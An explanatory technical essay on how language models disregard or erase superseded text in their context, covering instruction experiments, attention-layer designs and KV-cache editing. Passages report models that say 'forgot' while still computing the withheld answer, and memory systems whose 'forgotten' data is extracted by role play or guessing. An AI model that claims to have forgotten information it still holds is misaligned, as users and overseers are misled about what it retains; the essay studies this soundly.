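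Without an extra task, the models followed 86–89% of the instructions. With five maths problems added, they followed 67–72%. Mittal then put the instruction under an "important" heading and ended the prompt with the reminder "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." With these changes, compliance was 90–100% for every model and extra task. Even the longest prompts averaged only about 900 tokens, and the instruction was in the window throughout, so the lapses were failures to use it.

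The reminder probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The improved prompts also took the instruction out of its original wording and dropped the accompanying writing task, so the models had less to do. Compliance often rose above the level for the original prompt with no extra task, and a reminder can't restore more compliance than the extra task removed. In a smaller experiment, Mittal compared prompts containing one to five instructions with and without the reminder. The reminder raised the share of answers that followed every instruction by only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In one condition it lowered the share by 20 points, though each condition had only ten prompts.

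A cleaner demonstration leaves the context unchanged and adds a cue at the end. Li and Wang, in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, gave models several related items and had them elaborate on one. Later recall of the other items fell by 11.2 percentage points in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 24.9 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. A single prompt to "list every item by name" reversed the loss, so the items had still been available. In the larger model, a list of the item names recovered 98% of the loss when it came after the elaboration, but none when it came before.

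Corrections can lose their effect in the same way. *RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) scored how well models applied a user's correction, both at first and after the user had made two more. GPT-4o's score for translation fell from 4.76 to 4.32, and all the other models also got worse. The benchmark describes this as forgetting, but the first correction was still in the dialogue, so there was no lost text to restore. Repeating the correction would be a sensible first remedy.

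Mittal also found that compliance dropped by up to 50 points for instructions that apply at the end of an answer or govern its whole structure. Compliance with rules against using certain words hardly dropped. There were only six prompts of each type, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern makes sense because a ban on a word applies at every token, while an instruction about the last line applies only after the model has written everything else. "Don't mention Thursday" is a ban of this kind, so there is reason to expect models to obey it.

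### A later instruction adds text

Suppose the user writes "Ignore the first sentence." The causal mask lets an instruction affect only the tokens that come after it, so these words can't change the stored keys and values of "Thursday", "Correction" or "Monday".

One way it can do so is by changing their queries. In the four-token table from the first section, the final "on" had the query (2, 0, 1, 1), and "Thursday" got an attention weight of 0.24. The query comes from the hidden state of "on", to which lower layers can add information from the instruction. Suppose this changes the query to (2, 0, −1, 3). The score of "Thursday" then falls from 4 to 0, while the score of "Monday" stays at 6. If we leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum, the weight of "Thursday" drops to 0.04 and the weight of "Monday" rises to 0.81.

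This is a large improvement, but "Thursday" still has the key (1, 1, 2, 0) and the value (1, 0), so any later token with the original query would give it the old weight again. The model therefore has to suppress the passage again at every later token, in every head where the passage matters. An instruction can also use its own values to offset the contribution of "Thursday" to the output, but this depends on later tokens attending to both in the right proportion.

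Experiments on corrections fit this account. When Ding blocked the answer from attending to the correcting sentence, the old value influenced the answer more in all nine models. If the correction had already overwritten the old value, the answer would not have needed to attend to the correction. The correction therefore takes effect when the model computes the answer, where it competes with the statement it corrects.

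A warning before the passage could affect the states of "Thursday" themselves, but Ding's patching test with "Mistake:" suggests that this helps little.

An instruction can at best achieve functional erasure, where the model behaves as if the passage had never been there, although its states may still differ. No added text can achieve exact erasure, which would also require the states to be the same.

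### How well do models disregard text?

Some tests with "forgetting" in their names measure this kind of competition. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, test "selective forgetting" by filling a long text with pairs of contradictory facts, telling the model to prefer the later fact in each pair, and asking questions that depend on it. A model that answers "Monday" passes, even if it could still say that the meeting was once on Thursday.

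*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a larger test of in-context forgetting. The paper defines this as the ability to "selectively forget interference information while retaining useful knowledge in context" without changing the weights. By the definitions in the table above, this is ignoring. The benchmark has 2,000 multi-turn conversations, labelled with what the model should disregard and what it should keep.

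Advanced models did well when there was nothing to disregard, but struggled significantly when there was. Models with better recall were not better at disregarding text. This is plausible, because a model that easily finds relevant text may just as easily find text it should leave out. The effect of longer contexts varied by scenario, so Qian and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that long conversations make text harder to ignore. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the strongest models on ICF-Bench leaked a substantial fraction of the information they should have suppressed.

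An instruction can also fail to remove the effect of wording that it explicitly calls irrelevant. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a tool's description contained language about relieving strain, and models that used the tool gave lower ratings of how aversive their situation was. An added instruction told them to report only on task outcomes and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. The ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell, by about as much as before. Claude Opus 4.5 reacted differently and stopped using the tool. (The ban on words was easy by comparison, because a model can see whether it has written a word. It has no such check on a rating.)

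### A warning against anchoring

In a more practical test, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within the next 24 hours. It made each estimate after the first twice, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added. Comparing the two is a form of the counterfactual test.

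Adding the previous assessment increased Qwen3-8B's error in 46.2% of 4,580 cases and reduced it in 30.3%. To isolate the cause, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and raised only the previous estimate, from 10% to 90%. The new estimate rose by an average of 26.2 percentage points.

They then tried two instructions. One told the model to assess the current evidence before considering the previous assessment. This reduced the pull towards that assessment by 1.41 points but made no clear difference to accuracy. The other warned that the previous assessment could be inaccurate or outdated. It reduced the pull by 1.31 points, but the share of predictions that were worse than those made without any previous assessment rose by 3.95 points, and the average error rose by 0.39 points.

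A warning can reduce the pull of an earlier estimate and still do harm, possibly because the pull sometimes helps. Telling the model to distrust its earlier answer gives it no information about whether that answer was right. Suppose the current data alone lead to an estimate of 50%, the previous estimate was 80%, and the patient does end up on a ventilator. A new estimate of 60% is then better than 50%. If a warning makes the model overcorrect and estimate 45%, the pull is gone, but the prediction is worse than it would have been with no history at all.

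The experiment with warnings used only one small model, whose predictions were barely better than guessing (it scored 0.545, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact amount of harm may therefore mean little for a more capable model. The result is still a good reason to measure accuracy directly, because an experimenter who measured only the pull would have concluded that the warning worked.

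A rule outside the model did better. It accepted the estimate made with the previous assessment only if changes in the patient's breathing data clearly pointed in the same direction. Otherwise, it used the estimate made without that assessment. Among the predictions that the history made more or less accurate, the share made less accurate fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the rule accepted only 5.6% of the estimates made with history, so it worked mostly by discarding the history.

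### Avoiding a word while representing it

A model's internal states may still contain information about a subject it avoids mentioning. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with prompts like "Describe an arctic environment." They left some prompts as they were, added "Include white bear in the description" to others, and added "Do not mention white bear" to the rest. The prompts covered 17 subjects, including knives, passwords and self-harm.

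Llama-3.1-8B named the subject in 48.3% of its answers when the prompt asked for it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt prohibited it, so the prohibition worked every time as far as the wording of the answers goes.

Ramnauth and Scassellati then trained linear classifiers to detect each subject from the model's hidden states. At the tokens that named the subject, the average score peaked at 0.88 with the prohibition, about the same as with the request to include it, compared with 0.07 when the prompt didn't mention it. The high score is expected, since the prohibition contains the name. At the last token, the prohibition raised the score by up to 0.28 in the early layers, but by less in deeper layers. The prohibition came at the end of the prompt, so the name just before the last token may partly explain the early peak. Prohibitions that described the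 subject without naming it also raised the scores.

Answers written under a prohibition were also slightly closer in meaning to the prohibited subject than answers to the plain prompts, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. We can't tell from the classifiers whether the remaining information caused this. A model may need some representation of a subject to keep avoiding it.

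It is less clear that a prohibition can backfire. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does in most of nine open models. The researchers measured the probability of X after "do not mention X", with different amounts of other text in between. X was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest texts, which served as the baseline. But naming a word usually makes it more probable for a while, whether or not the sentence says "do not". A better test would compare "do not mention X" with a neutral sentence that also names X. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that their classifiers generally detected a subject less strongly after a prohibition than after a request to include it.

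### Not thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers gave a Claude model a harder task than avoiding a word. It had to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the control, the prompt told it not to think about that word. The model wrote the same sentence in both cases, so any difference had to be in its internal states.

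To measure this, the researchers found a direction in the model's states that corresponded to aquariums. They then calculated how closely the states at each token of the copied sentence lined up with it, and used directions for unrelated words as the baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most models still represented it above the baseline when told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation was present in the middle layers but returned to the baseline by the final layer. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline in the final layer, where it could affect the choice of the next word more directly.

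The difference depended on more than the negative word. Statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and "I often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference, or none. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as an instruction to do so. The models could therefore partly control how strongly they represented the word, but most of them couldn't bring that representation down to the baseline throughout the network.

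This doesn't meet the counterfactual test, because the baseline came from other words in the same run rather than from a prompt that never mentioned aquariums. A signal that disappears by the final layer could also have affected later tokens through the middle layers' keys and values. Still, the result for Opus 4.1 is what one would hope to see if only the output matters.

### Models trained to say "forgot"

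Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained models to withhold knowledge on request. The user puts a word such as "Paris" between special markers. If the user then asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should answer "forgot". If the marked word is "Japan", it should still answer "Paris". After training, Llama 2 7B said "forgot" for 85% of the questions it should have refused and answered 80% of the others correctly. On questions from a different subject area, it refused 92% of those it should have but answered only 43% of the others correctly. Without the training, the model never answered "forgot" when given only an instruction to do so.

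Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens showed "Paris" at a token near the end of the prompt, regardless of which word the user had marked. At the token where the model had to begin its answer, "forgot" became the top prediction only in the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models compute the answer and withhold it, or "pretend to forget".

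The example is clear, but the overall measurements are weaker evidence. Takashiro and colleagues also counted how often the correct answer was the leading candidate across the layers, and the averages ranged from 0 to 0.42. These figures are low whether they are numbers of layers, as the formula defines them, or shares of layers. But a low figure doesn't prove that the answer is gone. Models with only the last layer retrained scored between 0 and 0.05, even though that training couldn't have removed anything from the earlier layers. The logit lens evidently misses some information that a model can use.

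The experiment also differs from the meeting example in that the location of the Eiffel Tower is in the weights, whereas the old meeting day is in the context. It is therefore evidence about how a model withholds an answer, and only indirect evidence about how it treats a superseded statement. It does show that a reply of "I've forgotten" doesn't prove that the model has forgotten.

### When ignoring is enough

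For many purposes, the contents of the hidden states don't matter. A user who asks for the day of the meeting needs the answer "Monday", and even the largest pull that Ding measured would usually leave Monday as the more likely answer. Ignoring the earlier text also has an advantage over deleting it, because the model can still retrieve the day the user gave first. It takes one sentence and requires no access to the model's internals.

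Ignoring an earlier passage is most likely to be enough when the question has a definite answer, the current context clearly supplies that answer, and little else will depend on the reply. The passage must also be harmless if someone manages to extract it.

One can check this by changing the superseded day, for example by replacing the first sentence with "The meeting is on Wednesday", which keeps the length and structure of the context the same. If the answers don't change, the old day isn't affecting them. The counterfactual test can then show whether mentioning any earlier day has an effect. Indirect questions, such as which night to book a hotel for, are useful too, because a model's answers might still depend on Thursday even if they don't contain the word.

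If the model's probabilities are available, a tester can compare them for a given prompt by running it once with the passage and once without. Otherwise the tester has to sample many answers. If "Thursday" never appears in 300 independent answers, the tester can be 95% confident that its probability is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 1.8%, the tester needs about 3,400 answers with the passage and as many without it. That would be excessive for a question about one meeting, but it may be reasonable for a prompt that a company will use a million times.

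Such tests are less useful for estimates and judgments, because no single wrong word reveals the influence. A weaker influence can also come with worse predictions, as the clinical study showed. The tester needs to know the true outcomes, or at least how the model would have answered without the passage. Long tasks are risky as well, because an instruction has to work at every step, and any influence it fails to prevent becomes part of the text for later steps.

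Ignoring information is not enough to keep it secret. An assistant asked to forget a user's home address may avoid mentioning it but still reveal it to someone who asks indirectly. Xie and colleagues tested requests to forget on memory systems, which save information from conversations in an outside store. They wrote 50 long dialogues containing 135 such requests, and asked their questions in new sessions where the answer could come only from the store.

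Each dialogue also had a control version, with small talk in place of the requests. A system got credit for forgetting the address only if it could give the address in the control version. Otherwise, a system that had never saved the address would have passed. The questions also checked whether unrelated memories had survived, whether the system could learn a new address, and whether role play or yes-or-no guessing could extract the old one.

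No system fully met more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most met none. Xie and colleagues found that the systems either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

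## Attention designs that can drop earlier text

An instruction to ignore a passage leaves it where later tokens can still attend to it. Softmax normally gives every token a weight above zero, but some models have attention layers that cut off earlier text or reduce its influence. Even if one head gives a passage zero weight, the passage can still affect later tokens by another path through the layers.

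| Design | Is the weight exactly zero? | What determines which text goes | Can the content still arrive through other tokens' states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | yes, outside the window | distance | yes, up to about the window times the number of layers |
| Top-k selection | yes, for unselected entries | a learned score, new for each token | yes |
| Entmax | yes, below a threshold | the attention scores, new for each token and head | yes |
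| Selective attention | no, unless the model also prunes | the tokens that follow | yes, often by design |
| Forget gate | no | a learned gate at each later token | yes |
| Fixed-size state | no separate weight per token | learned gates and whatever the layer stores later | yes, the stored state is itself a relay |

None of these designs affects relay through written text, such as the promise of an agenda on Wednesday.

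### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window layer with window $w$, each token attends to itself and the $w-1$ tokens before it. The mask $M$ is minus infinity for older tokens. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, dates sparse and sliding-window attention to 2019 and 2020.

Suppose the window is four tokens and the text is the meeting example followed by "So the meeting is on". After one layer, the state of the final "on", the 19th token, depends on tokens 16 to 19. The second layer combines the first-layer states of those tokens, the oldest of which depends on tokens 13 to 16, so "Monday" is now within reach. Each further layer reaches three tokens further back, and the fifth layer reaches "Thursday", the fifth token. In general, $L$ layers with a window of $w$ tokens reach $L(w-1)$ tokens back.

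With only four layers, then, replacing "Thursday" with "Friday" would leave the next-token probabilities exactly the same, which standard attention can't guarantee. But the model loses the first sentence only because of its distance, and would lose it just as completely if it were true and the second sentence were the mistake.

Real models reach much further back. A model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens reaches about 131,000 tokens back, although content that passes through many intermediate tokens may be badly weakened. Many models also include layers with full attention. In the 32-layer version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, eight layers attend to the whole context. Even one such layer lets later tokens attend directly to "Thursday" at any distance.

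### Selecting the top entries

A top-k layer scores all the earlier text and attends only to the $k$ best matches. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models from DeepSeek that do this in about half of their layers. These layers first merge the keys and values of the context into one entry for every four tokens. A small network called an indexer then scores each entry against the current token. In the larger model, V4-Pro, attention uses the best 1,024 entries and the latest 128 tokens in unmerged form, and gives everything else a weight of exactly zero.

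In a context of a million tokens, that is 1,024 entries out of 250,000, or 0.4%. A context of fewer than about 4,000 tokens, such as a short conversation about a meeting, has fewer than 1,024 entries, so the selection drops nothing.

Text that the indexer doesn't select remains available, even in a long context. The indexer scores every entry again for each new token, so an entry that has gone unused for 10,000 tokens can be selected again when a question makes it relevant. Most of the other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of these entries, so a passage that the indexer never selects still contributes through those layers in heavily compressed form.

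Merging also combines the mistake with the start of its correction. If the groups of four start at the first token, then "Thursday", the full stop, "Correction" and the colon share an entry and can only be selected together. Neighbouring entries also overlap, so "Thursday" contributes to the next entry too. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) points out that, as a result, the cache no longer has an independent entry for each token and is valid only for the exact text that produced it.

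### Entmax and exact zeros

Instead of restricting which tokens softmax can see, a designer can replace softmax itself. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied a function called entmax, which turns scores $z_i$ into weights by

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i=\big[(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets with the plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax, and larger values give more zeros. Here it is on the scores of the four-token example from the first section:

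| Token | Score ÷ √4 | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Entmax, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 2 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Correction | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 3 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1 |
| on | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

With $\alpha=1.5$, the threshold is 0.59, which removes "Correction" and "on" but leaves "Thursday" with 17% of the weight. Entmax drops the lowest scores first, and a superseded value usually scores high because it fits the question. "Thursday" gets zero weight only if "Monday" scores at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ higher, which is 2 for $\alpha=1.5$ and 1 for $\alpha=2$.

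Entmax is more clearly useful against filler. Vasylenko and colleagues proved that adding a token with a low enough score leaves all the other entmax weights unchanged, whereas in softmax any added token lowers them. On a synthetic recall task, a version of entmax that adjusts the scores to the context length reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens after training on sequences of 64 tokens.

Entmax can also select whole blocks of text. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves et al., 2026) uses it to select a varying number of blocks depending on their scores, whereas top-k always selects the same number. It then applies ordinary softmax within the selected blocks. At 75% sparsity, this was about as accurate as full attention. Here too, the keys and values stay in the cache, so a block with zero weight for one token may get a large weight for the next.

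### Tokens that mask earlier tokens

Within a standard attention layer, "Monday" has no effect on how much the tokens after it take from "Thursday". Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, gave it one. Each token $k$ gets a number $S_{kj}\ge 0$ for how strongly it masks an earlier token $j$. The layer adds up these numbers and subtracts the total from the attention score:

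$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}-F\right)V,\qquad F_{ij}=\sum_{k<i}S_{kj}$$

The masking numbers come from one of the layer's existing heads, so the design adds no parameters. If "Monday" masks "Thursday" by 3 in the four-token example, the score of "Thursday" falls from 2 to −1. Its weight drops from 0.24 to 0.02, and the weight of "Monday" rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

Since $S$ is never negative, the total can't fall. "Thursday" therefore stays masked in that layer for every later token, whereas an instruction has to take effect again each time. The drawback is that the layer may be unable to help answer "Which day did I give first?"

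One test task closely resembles the meeting example. The model reads a line such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?" and has to give the latest value of x. Unlike a standard transformer, a small transformer with selective attention learned a general solution, in which each assignment masks earlier assignments to the same variable.

Leviathan and colleagues' models predicted ordinary text as well as standard models with about twice as many attention heads. The gains on six multiple-choice tests were smaller, under two percentage points. The researchers then added pruning, which permanently removes the most heavily masked token whenever a layer exceeds its memory budget, so its attention weight becomes exactly zero. With an extra training term that rewards masking, the models predicted text as well as the standard model, while their attention layers needed 16 times less memory at a context of 512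 tokens and 47 times less at 2,048, though both contexts are very short by current standards.

Even pruning a token doesn't necessarily remove its content. Leviathan and colleagues note that a token commonly masks another after absorbing its content. For example, their tokenizer splits "Barack Obama" into three tokens, and the last masks the first two once it represents the whole name. Similarly, if "Monday" has absorbed information about Thursday before masking "Thursday", later tokens can still get that information from "Monday".

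Expire-Span, a 2021 design, sets the time limit much earlier, giving each token a lifetime when the model reads it. After that lifetime ends, the token's attention weight is exactly zero. This can work for text that is obviously useful only briefly. But the model has to set the lifetime of "Thursday" before it reads the correction, when the sentence still looks true and important.

### A gate that fades everything before it

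Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, borrowed a mechanism from recurrent networks. At each token $t$, every head computes a gate $f_t$ between 0 and 1. The weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is then proportional to

$$F_{ij}\,e^{s_{ij}},\qquad F_{ij}=\prod_{l=j+1}^{i}f_l$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual score. If every gate is 0.9, a token 100 places back keeps a factor of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. That is the same as lowering its score by 10.5. The factor never reaches zero, and a head with gates close to 1 hardly fades anything.

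A gate acts on all the text before it, which limits its usefulness for corrections. The gates after "Monday" multiply the weights of "Thursday" and "Monday" equally, so they don't change the ratio between the two. Only the eight gates from the full stop after "Thursday" through "Monday" change it. At 0.9 each, they reduce the ratio from 0.37 to 0.16. A gate of 0.01 at "Correction" would cut the weight of "Thursday" a hundredfold relative to "Monday", but it would do the same to everything else before that point, including any mention of where the meeting is.

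Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on about 48 billion tokens, with contexts of 16,384 tokens. The gated transformer predicted text better than a standard one and did about as well on long-context tasks. Its predictions kept improving with more context up to 16,384 tokens, while those of three recurrent models stopped improving after about 10,000. The gated transformer also retrieved a single planted fact almost perfectly from anywhere within that 16,384-token context, which the recurrent models could not do.

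The main finding about this model is that it retains earlier text well. In some heads, attention faded quickly and covered only nearby text, but other heads spread their attention over the entire context. The test planted one fact and included no outdated version of it, so the result is little evidence of whether the gate helps with corrections.

### Layers with a fixed-size state

A linear-attention layer does away with the growing cache. It stores everything it has read in one matrix $S$, which in a simple version changes at each token by

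$$S_t=f_t\,S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value and $f_t$ is a gate. Later tokens read from the matrix by multiplying it with their query. After two statements about the same meeting, "Thursday" has no entry of its own that anyone could hide, because its value is added into the same numbers as everything else.

Some of these layers use the delta rule, which partly replaces an old value when a new one arrives under the same key. For a key of length 1 and without a gate, the update is

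$$S_t=S_{t-1}-\beta\,(S_{t-1}k_t-v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the matrix currently returns for that key, and $\beta$ sets how much of it to replace. For example, "Thursday" has the value (1, 0) and "Monday" has the value (0, 1), and both are stored in that order under one key for the day of the meeting. Simple addition returns (1, 1), an even mixture of the two days. The delta rule returns (0.09, 0.9) with $\beta=0.9$ and (0, 1) with $\beta=1$.

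This design comes closest of those here to what a person does with a correction, since the new day replaces the old one and unrelated content can stay. But how fully the old day is replaced depends on how closely the two keys match. If they overlap by only 0.8, a query that matches the old key still gets 0.36 of "Thursday" along with 0.8 of "Monday", even with $\beta=1$. The replacement also applies to only one head in one layer. Other heads may have stored the old day under different keys, and the states of the tokens between the original statement and the correction may already contain it.

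A fixed-size matrix also loses information that the model still needs. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use information theory to show that a model can't return more information about the text than its state has bits to hold. They tested this with tiny models that had to retrieve one of 128 stored pairs exactly. With a state of 64 numbers, the model was wrong 99.4% of the time. With the same state and one full-attention layer, it made no errors. The extra layer works because it adds its own growing memory, so, as they point out, the two models didn't have equal amounts of memory.

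### What the open-weight models of 2026 use

The same team examined 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 61 combined full-attention layers with layers that need fewer computing resources. In the median architecture among those 61, one layer in six had full attention.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its model card lists 93 layers, of which 24 use full attention and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. In those 69 layers, a 128 × 128 matrix replaces the per-token cache, as the blogger codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The matrix has 16,384 entries regardless of the conversation's length. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, cited in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), is also a hybrid, combining transformer layers with Mamba, a recurrent design.

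DeepSeek-V4 has no layer with ordinary full attention, but its heavily merged entries cover the whole context. All of these models therefore keep some access to old text. The hybrids do so mainly through their few full-attention layers, and Chen and colleagues report that silencing those layers makes retrieval collapse. K3 will probably not lose track of "Thursday", even though three quarters of its layers have a fixed-size state.

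K3 works badly when earlier text is missing. Moonshot trained it with its past reasoning left in the conversation, and developers have to send that reasoning back with every request. In the model card's example, K3 lists five random numbers in its reasoning but shows the user only three. When the user asks for the other two, K3 should give them from its earlier reasoning. In the Kimi K3 announcement (2026), Moonshot warns that quality may become highly unstable if a program leaves this reasoning out.

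### Sleep-like consolidation

*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) describes SleepGate, a method for dealing with outdated values that is inspired by the way sleep seems to help brains weaken old memories. The model periodically pauses its normal work to review the KV cache. One component gives each entry a signature for what it is about and flags the entry if a later one has a similar signature. A small network then gives every entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the model adds $5\ln r$ to that entry's attention scores. For $r=0.01$ this is −23, which makes the entry's weight negligible but not zero.

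The full design can also delete entries or merge several into one, but the experiment used only the score penalty, applied in a second pass over the text. The second pass should weaken relay as well as direct reading, because the model recomputes the later states with the outdated entries suppressed.

Xie tested a model with four layers and 793,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than an ordinary chat model. The model read synthetic streams that assigned one item between 1 and 30 values in turn, and it then had to give the latest value.

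| Values in the stream | SleepGate, right answers | Same transformer with its full cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

The first row undermines the comparison. The ordinary transformer was right only 8% of the time even with a single value, when no outdated value could interfere, so it had evidently not learned the basic task of repeating a value. SleepGate's training included a separate objective for recalling current values and the ordinary model's did not, which could account for much of the gap. A fair test would start from a transformer that gets the first row right.

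SleepGate did worse at 30 values, where 62% of its answers were outdated values. The more plausible of Xie's explanations is that the signatures can't distinguish so many similar entries, so the network gives some of the old ones high retention scores. Xie also suggests that small remnants of weight on the 29 old entries add up, but at a penalty of −23, all 29 together would have about three billionths of the weight of one unpenalised entry with the same score. Wang and Sun's much longer streams would be far harder.

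### Saving memory or removing mistakes

Developers of downloadable models plainly use these designs to cut costs. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, and its report presents the design as a way to make such contexts affordable to run. Moonshot credits Kimi Delta Attention, together with caching, for K3's low price per token. Chen and colleagues, who think hybrids are also more capable, accept that cost alone could explain why the industry builds them.

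Selective attention and SleepGate are meant to stop unneeded or outdated text from doing harm. Leviathan and colleagues describe the memory savings from selective attention as a side benefit. But the evidence for both designs comes from small research models, and neither lets a user choose which passage to drop.

Saving memory and undoing the influence of superseded statements require dropping different text. To save memory, a model should drop text that is old or has little to do with the current question, because losing it rarely changes the answer. But a superseded statement is often recent and relevant to the question. "The meeting is on Thursday" may be one sentence away from its correction, and it shares nearly all its words with the question "On which day is the meeting?", so a good indexer should rank it near the top.

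## Deleting a passage from the cache or recomputing without it

None of these designs lets a user remove just the Thursday sentence. A program that runs the model can, because it controls the KV cache. Deleting the entries for "Thursday" takes almost no time, but it takes much longer to correct the later entries, which the model computed with "Thursday" in the context.

### Exact and functional erasure

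Functional erasure concerns only the model's behaviour, while exact erasure also requires the stored states to match, apart from rounding, what the model would compute from the edited text. With standard attention, this applies to every remaining key and value.

In their work on KVEraser, Li and colleagues express functional erasure as a condition on probabilities. Let $C$ be the cache that the model would compute from the text without the passage, and let $\widehat{C}$ be the cache that an editing method produces. Then for a request $u$, and for every answer $a$ that the model would be likely to give from $C$,

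$$p(a\mid \widehat{C},u)\approx p(a\mid C,u)$$

Exact erasure satisfies this for every possible request. Functional erasure may satisfy it for the requests someone has tested and fail on others.

### Which cache entries stay valid

Suppose the conversation opens with the prefix "Please book a room." and continues with the meeting example. The passage to erase is "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction:" and the suffix is "the meeting is on Monday." The prefix tokens' cache entries are already correct for the text without the passage, because the causal mask kept those tokens from attending to it, but the suffix tokens' entries are incorrect because those tokens did attend to it.

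First-layer keys and values depend only on the token and its position, because the model computes them before any attention takes place. From the second layer on, the key and value of "Monday" come from a state that may contain information about Thursday.

A program can handle the two groups of entries in several ways:

| Method | Entries of the passage | Entries of the suffix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
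| Tell the model to ignore the passage | kept | kept | functional erasure at best |
| Delete and shift | deleted | kept, with new positions | functional erasure at best |
| Recompute part of the suffix | deleted | partly recomputed | functional erasure at best |
| Recompute the whole suffix | deleted | all recomputed | exact erasure |
| Insert learned entries | replaced | kept | functional erasure at best |

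Shifting is possible because many models encode a token's position by rotating its key. After deleting the passage, the program can rotate the suffix keys to match their new positions. This fully corrects the first layer, but the layers above still contain the information about Thursday.

Programs also delete cache entries to save memory, which is called eviction. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each deletion would change the attention output. The model writes a few short trial continuations, and the method uses them to estimate which entries will matter least to the real answer, then deletes those. With a limit of 128 entries, Mistral-7B averaged 40.3 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 42.5 with the full cache. The calculation assumes that all other values stay the same. That assumption is harmless for eviction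 but not for erasure, because the values of the suffix tokens can still carry the deleted passage's influence.

### The cost of recomputing

When a model processes $L$ new tokens after $n$ cached ones, each new token attends to the cached tokens, the new tokens before it, and itself. The number of query–key comparisons in each head is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}(n+i)=Ln+\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

Take a context with a 1,000-token prefix, a 200-token passage to erase and an 8,800-token suffix:

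| Method | Tokens to process | Comparisons per head |
|---|---|---|
| Process all the remaining text again | 9,800 | 48.0 million |
| Keep the prefix, recompute the suffix | 8,800 | 47.5 million |
| Recompute only the last 15% of the suffix | 1,320 | 12.1 million |
| Recompute only the first 15% of the suffix | 1,320 | 2.2 million |
| Compute 200 replacement entries | 200 | 0.22 million |

Keeping the prefix saves only 1% of the comparisons, because early tokens have few tokens before them to attend to. Recomputing the suffix takes 216 times as many comparisons as computing replacement entries. The feed-forward networks do the same amount of computation for every token, so for them the ratio is 44. Total response time improves by less, because every method also has to process the question and generate an answer.

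The position of the passage matters a great deal. If the same 200 tokens came after 9,000 others, with only 800 following, recomputing the suffix would take 7.5 million comparisons, about four times the 1.8 million needed to compute replacements. Exact erasure therefore takes little compute if someone spots the mistake soon after it enters the context.

### Learned entries that cancel the passage

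KVEraser replaces the passage's cache entries with the same number of new ones in the same positions, and leaves the suffix entries unchanged. The new entries must both remove the passage and offset whatever the suffix entries still contain because of it.

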